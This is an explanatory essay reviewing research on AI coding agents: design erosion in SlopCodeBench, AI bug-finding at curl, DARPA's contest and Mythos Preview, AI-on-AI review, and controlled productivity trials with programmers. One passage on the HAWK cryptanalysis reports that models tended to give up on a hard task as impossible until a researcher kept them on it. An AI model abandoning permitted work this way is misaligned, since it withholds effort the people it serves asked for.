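A test that ends when a program is first finished cannot detect design flaws that only cause trouble when the program is later changed. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents therefore extend their own programs repeatedly. The 36 problems have three to eight stages each, 196 in all. In one problem, an agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other programming languages and then searches by code structure. An agent that initially assumed Python in every part of the tool has to rewrite much of it. At each stage, the agent receives only the new specification and the existing code, with no record of its earlier reasoning.

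Besides running hidden tests, Orlanski and colleagues measure how much of a program's complexity has piled up in a few complicated functions, which they call *erosion*. They first give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

A function's complexity here is the number of independent paths through it, which goes up by one with each decision. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

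Suppose the clinic's program has one long booking function, with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and ten short functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines. The long function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160, and the short ones have a mass of 4 × 4 = 16 each, also 160 in total. Erosion is 160/320, or 0.5. An agent then has to add the rule about urgent slots. If it adds four more decisions and 21 more lines to the long function, that function's mass rises to 20 × 11 = 220, and erosion rises to 220/380, or 0.58. If it writes a separate function with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines, erosion falls to 160/345, or 0.46.

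Agents usually chose the first way. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of their attempts, and *verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, rose in 75.5 per cent. On one problem, a model's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Erosion averaged 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for 473 Python projects that Orlanski and colleagues took from public repositories. Verbosity averaged 0.44 for agents and 0.19 for those projects.

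Erosion also rose in 53 per cent of the human projects. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that agents' code erodes five times as fast per step, but each step for an agent adds a major feature, while a step in a human project is a recorded change that may be a one-line correction.

No agent got through a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8 per cent of the stages, or 29 of 196. Newer models have hardly improved on this. Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the benchmark, lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3 per cent, or three more stages. The scoring is harsh, because a mistake in the second stage can make the agent fail every later one, and the hidden tests cover unusual cases that the agent has to anticipate. Opus 5.5 passed 74 per cent of the stages when only the tests of explicitly specified features were counted. No people attempted the problems, so nobody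 knows whether a good programmer would do much better.

Tidiness has improved more than correctness. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity was 0.16, below the human average, although its erosion was still 0.56. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid sloppy code reduced its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but the share of stages at which it passed every test fell from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent.

This result is strange if low erosion means good design, since a tidy structure is meant to make later changes easier. Eight stages may be too few for the benefit to show, or these measures may miss the decisions that matter most. The erosion formula would not detect a booking rule in the wrong part of the clinic's system, as long as the functions were short.

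### Libraries, interfaces and architecture

Another way to judge a design is to see whether others can use it. A *library* is a collection of functions that many programs share, and a good one has to suit programs that its designer has never seen. LibraryDesignBench measures whether other agents can use the libraries that an agent designs. Snorkel AI reports that Opus 5.5 leads with 48.9 per cent. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) introduced a related test, MiniCode, in which agents must merge several specialised programs into one shared library with as little total code as possible. Code size is easy to measure, but it is only a rough sign of whether the designer has found the right things to share.

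In *Generative UI* (2025), Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues at Google had a model build an interactive page in answer to each request. Raters greatly preferred these pages to a chatbot's usual formatted text. They preferred pages made by human experts to the model's, but by a smaller margin, and the model's page was at least comparable in about half of the cases. That is close to parity on a real design task, but the raters judged only finished pages, not how well they would work over a year of use or how easily they could be extended.

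Evidence on *architecture*, the division of a large system into parts, is weaker and older. Dhar, Vaidhyanathan and Varma (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Architectural Design Decisions?*, gave models design problems that programmers had recorded and compared the models' decisions with the programmers' own. GPT-4's decisions were relevant and accurate but fell short of human quality. This method scores a good alternative lower for being different, and it is reliable only if the programmers chose well. A fair test would be to build both versions and maintain them for several years, which used to be far too expensive. At the prices of the 2026 projects, researchers could now afford to do this many times over.

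### Whether a design can be recovered from the code

Peter Naur, a computer scientist who later won the Turing Award, would have expected trouble from agents that start each stage with only the code. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the understanding in programmers' minds, which he called a *theory*, and that code and documents are secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world and why it is the way it is, and can see how to fit in a new requirement.

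Naur's chief example was a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the code, full documentation and advice from the first group. Even so, several of its proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and added patches that would have spoiled its structure. The first group saw the problem at once and found simple solutions within the existing design. After other people had worked on the compiler for years without that guidance, the original structure was still visible but no longer very useful.

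Agents in SlopCodeBench piled patches on patches in much the same way, as did agents in the last days of Carlini's project, where each new agent started with no memory and relied on notes from earlier agents. This fits Naur's argument but does not establish it. Agents may patch long functions to pass the tests quickly, not because they have lost the reasons for the design. Researchers could test between these explanations by giving half of the agents a full record of their earlier reasoning.

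The Bun translation is evidence against Naur. Rust requires programmers to state how long each piece of data must stay in memory, and much of this was not explicit in the Zig code, where the team had relied partly on paying close attention. Before the translation, agents traced how the program used every data field and recorded their conclusions in a table for other agents. They had recovered part of the theory from the code, and it was good enough to produce a working program. Sumner, who had the theory, was there to read the table and correct the process, which helps Naur's case a little.

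An agent can recover this kind of knowledge because the program's behaviour depends on it, but other knowledge cannot be recovered from the program. If the clinic's program holds back two slots every morning and nobody recorded why, an agent can find the rule but cannot tell whether one slot would be enough on Fridays. Records would help, and agents can keep far more of them than people do, including every rejected alternative. Naur thought that a theory of a program could never be fully written down, but he described it by what its owner can do. An agent that could explain the program, justify it and extend it well would meet that description, however it acquired that ability.

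Naur also believed that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. He advised discarding the old code and having a new team solve the problem from scratch, which few organisations could afford in 1985. If agents can rebuild a program for a few hundred dollars, losing that understanding matters much less, as long as someone still knows what the program is for.

It is less clear whether people keep the theory when agents write the code. Sumner chose a line-by-line translation partly so that the team could still maintain Bun, and reports that anyone who understood the Zig version will understand the Rust one. *Bun's migration from Zig to Rust as a potential case study* is more doubtful, because the code has grown from about 600,000 lines to over a million and Claude was already writing most of Bun before the translation. Still, Sumner's team began with a program that people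 had designed. A clinic that commissions its system from an agent would have no such team. If the manager disliked a later design, nobody on the staff would know enough to replace it with a better one, so machines could keep the design work even where people had once been better at it.

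## Evidence on finding errors in software

Error-catching is easier to score than design because researchers can count how many of a program's known bugs a person or a machine finds. When researchers tested people this way, the participants overestimated how many bugs they had found.

### How many bugs people find

In the 1970s Michael Fagan of IBM turned reading code into a formal procedure called an *inspection*. About four people meet for two hours at most. One of them, usually the programmer, explains the program piece by piece while everyone looks for errors. They write each error down and leave the repair for later. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) reports on a business program of 4,439 lines that the insurer Aetna developed this way. The inspections found 82 per cent of the errors discovered by the end of the program's first six months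 in use. The programmers' own tests found the rest. The project took 46.5 working days, including the meetings, compared with the 62 that Aetna's planning software had predicted.

Fagan warned that these results might not be typical. The 82 per cent figure also excludes errors that nobody noticed in those six months, so the true share was probably lower.

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, avoided this problem by using programs whose faults they already knew. They recruited 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. The four programs had between 145 and 365 lines each and 34 faults in total. Each participant read one program without running it, tested another against its specification without seeing the code, and tested a third with inputs chosen to make every line run at least once.

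Participants found half of the faults on average, with individual scores ranging from none to all of them. The professionals also found half, but thought they had found three quarters.

Overall, the professionals found about 16 percentage points more of the faults by reading the code than by testing it, but the best method depended on the type of fault. Reading found nearly half of the faults in how parts of a program pass data to one another, while testing against the specification found 31 per cent. For faults in the order or conditions of a program's steps, testing against the specification found two thirds and reading found 43 per cent.

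A test reveals a fault only if the tester chooses an input that triggers it and then notices that the output is wrong. The participants ran tests that made 68 per cent of the faults visible, but they noticed only 70 per cent of those.

People also differ in what they overlook. *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (Basili, 1997) describes a later NASA project in which two developers read all the code. Both readers found the same fault in only 26 per cent of cases, which is roughly what we would expect if each independently found 40 to 50 per cent of the faults. Basili was disappointed because he had expected more consistent reading, but the low overlap means that a second human reader is well worth having.

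### Older tools and AI tools

Programmers have used machines to find bugs for decades. A *static analyser* examines code without running it and flags patterns that often cause trouble, such as using a piece of memory after releasing it. A *fuzzer* runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records any crashes. Both are inexpensive and can run continuously, but neither checks whether a program does what it is meant to do. If a clinic's booking program gave two patients the same slot without crashing, a fuzzer would not record an error.

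The best-documented comparison of AI with older tools comes from curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. Its developers had used static analysers and fuzzers for years, yet *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that AI tools led them to fix 200 to 300 more bugs in eight to ten months. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, considers AI tools significantly better at finding mistakes than any traditional analyser. They can detect when a comment does not match what the code does. They can also draw on the published rules for internet protocols, and check code for types of computer on which the team cannot run its other tools.

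In 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google's researchers then searched for the same bug with a fuzzer and did not find it in 150 hours of processor time. By August 2025, Big Sleep had found 20 vulnerabilities in open-source programs. It found and reproduced each one without human help, and a human expert checked each report before Google sent it.

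### Why an error-finder has to prove its suspicions

Most AI error-finders work in roughly this way:

1. An agent maps the program and decides which parts deserve attention.
2. It reads those parts and lists possible faults.
3. For each suspicion, it writes a test that should misbehave if the fault is real, and runs it.
4. It discards the suspicions it cannot demonstrate, or marks them as doubtful.
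5. It writes a report, often with a suggested repair.

If an agent suspected that a clinic's booking program could give two patients the same slot, it would send two requests for that slot at the same moment and check whether both succeeded.

The third step matters because most code is correct. Two numbers describe how well an error-finder works. *Recall* is the share of real faults that it reports, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are real faults. Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions, of which 1 per cent are faulty. A tool flags 90 per cent of the faulty functions, but also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the sound ones:

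true reports = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

The tool's recall is 90 per cent, but only 90 of its 585 reports identify real faults, so its precision is about 15 per cent. If a programmer needs an hour to check each report, they will find one real fault per six and a half hours of checking, on average.

Now suppose that the tool must demonstrate each fault with a test before reporting it. It succeeds for 90 per cent of the real faults it has flagged, and 2 per cent of the false alarms also pass. It then reports 81 real faults and about 10 false ones, so recall falls to 81 per cent and precision rises to 89 per cent.

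Precision also falls when a program has fewer faults. If only 10 of the 10,000 functions were faulty, the original tool would report 9 real faults and about 500 false ones. A tool that seems useful on a program with many faults may therefore produce too many false reports to seem useful on a program with few.

### Contests and large-scale searches

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran a contest between automatic error-finders called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The seven finalists' systems had to find vulnerabilities in real open-source programs, prove that they existed and repair them. *SoK* (2026) describes these systems as fully autonomous and built around language models. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, the rules prohibited human help.

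DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports on the final of a contest in which AI systems searched 54 million lines of code for 63 vulnerabilities planted by the organisers. The systems found 54 of them, or 86 per cent, compared with 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier, and repaired 43. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. On average, they submitted a repair in 45 minutes.

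The 86 per cent is the combined score of seven systems, so it does not show the recall of any one of them. DARPA's often-quoted cost of $152 is lower than the cost of finding a new flaw, because it counts every team's successes, even when several teams found the same flaw. The whole final cost $359,000, including $82,000 for language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Dividing the total by the 72 different vulnerabilities gives about $5,000 each, which is still modest for security work, and most of that paid for seven systems to search the same programs. DARPA then offered the finalists bonuses for searching important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

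A month later Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the model had listed 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical, with the outside firms checking most of them. They found that 90.6 per cent were real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them.

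Precision of 90 per cent is unusually high on this scale. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

Recall is much harder to measure in real software, because nobody has a list of all the bugs. The best available method is to search again with a better error-finder and see what the first one missed. For example, Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to search version 148 of Firefox. Two versions later it searched again with Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities, more than ten times as many as after the first search. Most of them were probably already there the first time, in which case Opus 4.6 had found fewer than one in ten. Mythos Preview may turn out to have missed as large a share once a better model searches the same code.

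Finding flaws had also become faster than fixing them. Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 serious vulnerabilities, of which they had fixed 75 by 22 May. The number was low partly because many of the reports were recent. But each repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

### What happened to curl

Maintainers have to read the reports, so their experience is a good test of precision. At first, members of the public sent curl chatbot-generated reports, many of which described functions that did not exist. The project stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026. By then, fewer than one report in twenty was valid, according to a summary of Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*.

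The reports improved within weeks. By April the junk had given way to what Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, called the "high quality chaos era". Better models are the more likely cause of the increase in good reports, because ending the rewards only removed one reason to send junk. By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. In July the team stopped accepting reports so that its members could rest.

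Mythos Preview first searched curl, also in May, when an outside user ran it on 178,000 lines of code and sent the team a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team accepted one, of low severity, and considered another an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The report also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms among them. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than the AI tools that had already searched curl, and concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing.

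That may be unfair to Mythos, since earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. But Mythos had not found everything. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that six flaws found by another company's AI system, Aisle, received official identifiers in 2026. By November the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that one of the 22 fixed in October was of high severity, the first since 2023. Many of these flaws must have been in the code that Mythos searched.

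On 5 November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 vulnerability reports at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about.

The scanner's precision was therefore 91 per cent if any bug counts and 11 per cent if only vulnerabilities do. Some of the difference arises because the team had recently raised its standard for a vulnerability. Stenberg notes that human reporters also struggle to tell vulnerabilities from other bugs. But the scanner did worse than usual, as ordinary bugs made up 80 per cent of this batch, compared with about 43 per cent of the reports curl received earlier in the year.

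Stenberg also observed that AI tends to find bugs that no user has encountered. Users report a bug after trying to do something and failing, whereas an AI tool may combine options that nobody would use together and show that the result is wrong. Such a bug is real, and an attacker might sometimes exploit it, but fixing it can take time away from problems that people have.

### A flaw in the mathematics

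Some errors are in the method a program uses, so even code that implements the method perfectly would be unsafe. HAWK was a method for *digital signatures*, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers intended it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review.

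In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic used the AI model Mythos Preview to find an attack that greatly weakened HAWK, a cryptographic method. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the method the next day, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

HAWK's security depended on a hard problem about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The work needed to solve this problem grows exponentially with a number called the *block size*, β, so it is roughly 2^(cβ) steps for some constant c. The new attack approximately halved the block size, and

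2^(cβ/2) = √(2^(cβ)).

The attacker therefore needs only about the square root of the original number of steps. A task of 2¹²⁸ steps, for example, would take about 2⁶⁴. The discovery did no harm because no one was using HAWK to protect real systems, and it came before HAWK could become a standard.

A human researcher still played an important part. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes prompts in which the researcher complains that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The researcher kept telling the model to aim for a publishable result and refused to let it switch to other targets. The researcher had to choose a worthwhile problem and persist with it, but did not have to find the flaw.

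On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a much more important discovery. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently found mathematical flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws had been there from the start. They do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers, and the companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies decided to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

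The companies are keeping the details and their methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work the models did alone. But cryptographers come to trust a scheme by trying to break it for years, and they had missed these weaknesses. Far more experts had presumably examined the schemes in daily use than had examined HAWK.

### Everyday bugs

AI agents are well suited to finding vulnerabilities partly because many have an obvious sign, such as a crash or a stranger reading private data. An agent can recognise these signs without knowing much about the program's purpose. For most everyday bugs, whether the behaviour is wrong depends on what somebody wanted the program to do. This can be a problem in security too. In the three false alarms in curl's May report, the program was doing what its documentation described.

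In the best recent test on ordinary bugs, by Paina and colleagues, the top model found about a fifth of them. People found 50 per cent in 1985, but they were checking programs of a few hundred lines with written specifications, while the agents were checking projects that averaged 57,000 lines.

AI code reviewers have done better in tests on short pieces of code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then used these examples to train a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. The critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the same kind of code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports.

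An AI review can also change which parts of the code a human reviewer examines. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Rosalia Tufano and colleagues had 29 experts review programs with planted problems, some with an AI-written review to start from and some without. The experts who had the AI review found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. They tended to concentrate on the places the AI had pointed out instead of searching the rest of the code. If the AI misses a serious bug, a person who relies on its review may well miss it too.

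The AI models in both experiments were far weaker than those of late 2026. Curl's experience is more recent but less controlled. Its developers use two AI reviewers alongside human reviewers on pull requests. Stenberg says that the code they accept would be worse without the AI reviewers, but that these have not replaced the human ones.

### When AI checks AI

If machines take over error-catching, AI will mostly be checking code that AI wrote. This works badly if the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the writer. If a program has 100 bugs and each reviewer catches 80 per cent of them, two reviewers who miss bugs independently will leave only 4, but two who miss exactly the same bugs will leave 20, as many as one reviewer would leave alone.

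There is good evidence that different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared many models' answers to test questions. On one widely used set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Errors were especially similar among the more accurate models, even those from different companies. These were not programming questions, but the coding agents in the repeat of the missile experiment also failed together far more often than would be expected by chance.

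An AI reviewer can still catch many of an AI writer's mistakes. OpenAI's critic came from the same family as the ChatGPT models whose code it checked, but it did better than the human reviewers. Checking differs from writing because the reviewer has the finished code to examine. An agent can also run the code, which will expose a crash even if both the writer and the reviewer missed the error.

Running the code helps less when the writer and the reviewer misunderstand the task in the same way. Many agents in the missile experiment calculated the same wrong circle, and a tester with that misconception would have passed their programs. Using a reviewer model from another company might not help, since agents from different companies made this mistake. It would be better to give the reviewer a source of information that the writer did not have, such as an independent solution or a conversation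 with the customer.

Nobody can yet reliably quantify how much this matters for ordinary software. In the Bun translation, two AI reviewers checked each change and missed at least 19 new bugs, but we don't know how many they caught, so we can't calculate the share they found. A good experiment would have the same model, a different model and a person review real programs containing bugs that AI had introduced, then compare which bugs each found. The human review would be valuable even if the person found fewer bugs, as long as they were bugs the models missed.

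### Where machines are ahead

Machines can search existing programs for vulnerabilities faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale than people can, and they now do much of this work. Stenberg reports that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of security reports curl received over a few months in late 2026. People had studied curl and Firefox for decades without finding the flaws that AI found in 2026. This is strong evidence that machines can find flaws people miss, but it does not show that they find every flaw people would.

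AI tools are not clearly better than human programmers at judging whether a bug matters. They overrate the severity of bugs and write reports that are far too long. Their proposed fixes for curl were sometimes almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

There is no fair comparison of people and AI models on everyday bugs, largely because having people do the inspections would be so expensive. At the speeds Fagan recorded, a team can inspect between about 150 and 540 lines of code an hour. Four people inspecting the 20 projects that Paina and colleagues used would need roughly 5 to 17 working years in total for the meetings alone. One of the cheaper models went through all 20 for $131. Even if the people found three times as many bugs, few organisations would pay for their work, so machines could take over much of it without ever matching a careful human team.

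An AI error-finder of 2026 would probably find the double booking and the exposed appointments in the clinic's program easily, and the late reminders if it tested the dates when the clocks change. Nothing would point it to the missing urgent slots, which the receptionist would notice on the first morning.

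## Controlled experiments with working programmers

Most programmers use AI tools rather than compete with them, so much of the research measures how much more they get done with a tool than without one. Comparing users with non-users is a poor way to measure this. Suppose half of a company's programmers adopt a new tool and finish twice as many tasks as the rest. The tool may have doubled their output, or the quickest programmers may have been the first to try it. Such comparisons can also understate a tool's benefit. Hua (2026) points out in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* that people may save the strongest model for their hardest tasks, which take longer, so the best model can look like the worst.

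Random assignment avoids both problems. If a coin toss decides who gets the tool, or which tasks a programmer may use it on, skill and enthusiasm don't influence the choice. The groups can still differ by chance, so researchers report a confidence interval with each result. These intervals are often wide because experienced programmers are expensive and few of them agree to have their working methods assigned at random, which keeps samples small.

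### The Copilot trials

GitHub Copilot began as a tool that suggested code while a programmer typed. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested it on 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022, just before its general release (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Each had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that reads the text of a request and produces the text of a reply. They were done when their code passed 12 tests, which they could see from the start. Anyone who finished within half an hour earned $160, and the pay fell in steps to $20 for those who took more than two and a half hours.

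The programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8 per cent, with a confidence interval from 21 to 89 per cent. This means they worked about 2.3 times as fast, so the usual description, "55.8 per cent faster", understates the difference. The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the choice of task probably matters more. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that a basic web server is unlike most programming work and probably resembles much of the model's training data.

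Trials inside companies found smaller effects, according to the review of earlier work in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). At Google, 96 developers worked on a realistic task in C++, and those with AI were 21 per cent faster. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the developers' proficiency and familiarity with the task. At ANZ Bank, about 100 people solved short Python problems over six weeks and were 42 per cent faster with Copilot. The bank's weaker Python programmers gained most, whereas at Google the senior developers did.

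Cui and colleagues ran a much larger trial, with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with the AI assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that junior developers got most of the benefit, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites figures showing that access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 13 to 22 per cent at Microsoft and by 8 to 9 per cent at Accenture. Both ranges are below 26 per cent, so the size of the effect probably depends a good deal on the company and on what the researchers count.

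Even in a randomized experiment, pull request counts can be a misleading measure of productivity. A programmer with an AI tool may split the same work into more pull requests, or write longer code that does no more than before. Measured output then rises without any increase in useful work.

### Sixteen programmers who knew their projects well

Becker and colleagues at METR settled the list of tasks before deciding which ones allowed AI. They recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers recorded their screens and reported the hours they spent, including time on changes that reviewers asked for. Because every developer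 did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in ability between developers mostly cancelled out.

The trial ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When the developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1.

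The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The raw average times differed by 34 per cent, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates. The 19 per cent figure corrects for this.

The developers had expected the opposite, predicting that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 per cent. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

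The screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

The projects were also hard for AI to help with. On average, they were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. AI slowed the developers down more on the tasks they knew best. They also said it did not use the unwritten knowledge they relied on, the same problem as with the clinic's urgent slots. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have saved time even then.

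### When programmers would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many open-source developers were already using coding agents. It included ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the original developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval for the change in time: −38 to +9 per cent), and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (−15 to +9 per cent). Both intervals include zero, but METR was more worried that the trial no longer measured what it was supposed to measure.

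More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some of them. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another never finished any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

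Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on six of them and eight hours on the other four, for a total of 38 hours out of 100, or 38 per cent. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of only 10 per cent, even with a fair coin, because the remaining six are not typical of the developer's work.

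Agents had also made it harder to measure how long a task took, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concluded that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and by more than the raw results suggest, but that its data were very weak evidence about how much.

### Comparing one model with another

If programmers won't give up AI, researchers can still compare two models. Hua did this after a US export control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, when the model had been available for three days. The ban lasted 19 days, and most Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua followed the public GitHub pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users and compared the changes in their results with those of 8,908 people who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The study did not assign people to groups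 at random, but the Fable 5 users did not choose when to lose the model, which removes part of the usual bias.

Access to Fable 5 had no significant effect on the share of pull requests that were merged (accepted into the project) within a week. The estimated effect was an increase of 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Five other model upgrades in 2026 made no significant difference either. During the ban, the Fable 5 users opened as many pull requests as before, about five a day each.

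This result is weaker evidence against the better model than it looks. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already getting 93 per cent of their pull requests merged within a week, so the merge rate had little room to rise. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, 95 per cent were merged by the people who opened them and 90 per cent had no approval from anyone else, so a merge in these projects mostly means that the author was satisfied. When Fable 5 came back, its former users named it in only 27 per cent of their pull requests.

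In a more controlled pilot, published on 30 November as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to maximize the speed of a *fine-tuning* script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked roughly 1.8 times as fast.

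Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back easy tasks, and everyone had some AI model, so they had less reason to refuse to take part. But the task was one script with a goal that could be scored by timing, which is the kind of work AI does best. The result might be quite different for a clinic's booking system.

The speed-up of 1.8 times seems hard to reconcile with Hua's result, probably more because the studies measured different things than because they used different models. METR timed people on a fixed goal, whereas Hua counted pull requests, which can grow in size and difficulty without growing in number. Both results could be right if programmers used Fable 5 to attempt harder work, as Dijkstra would have predicted. They could also have done the same work with less effort.

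### Why programmers misjudge the gain

The developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, but the freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial underestimated it. On average, they said Copilot had increased their productivity by 35 per cent, well below the measured effect. Because the error can go in either direction, survey answers can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount.

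People's estimates in both trials were close to what they would have said without doing the work. Peng and colleagues' control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration of Copilot, also gave an average estimate of 35 per cent. METR's developers predicted a saving of 24 per cent and remembered one of 20, so the experience seems to have barely changed their minds. Their forecasts for individual tasks were fairly good (the correlation with the real times was about 0.6), so they were not bad at judging time in general. But a programmer sees each task done only once, with AI or without it, and has to imagine the other version.

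A survey answer is therefore mostly evidence of what people think of the tool. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. Behavior may be better evidence. Developers who turn down paid work rather than do it without AI clearly value the tool, although this may be because it saves them effort rather than time.

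The productivity gain from AI depends on how researchers measure it. Suppose that AI lets a programmer build a page of statistics for a clinic's manager in one hour instead of ten, a tenfold speed-up. Without AI, nobody would have built the page, because it was worth only two hours of a programmer's time. The programmer therefore produced two hours' worth of value in one hour, a twofold gain. METR accordingly distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people used to do, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. Other researchers have been less consistent. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, where a typical study uses five.

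### Later changes and lost practice

Code that saves a programmer an hour today could take a colleague two extra hours to work with next year. Borg and colleagues tested whether AI assistance causes this problem in a late 2024 experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Other participants then received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI.

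The second group took about as long whether or not AI had helped to write the code they started from, and the quality of their own code did not differ significantly. Borg and colleagues estimate that any benefit to the second group was small at most and very uncertain. Programmers who used the assistants to add the first feature took 31 per cent less time, although the researchers did not assign people at random in this part of the study.

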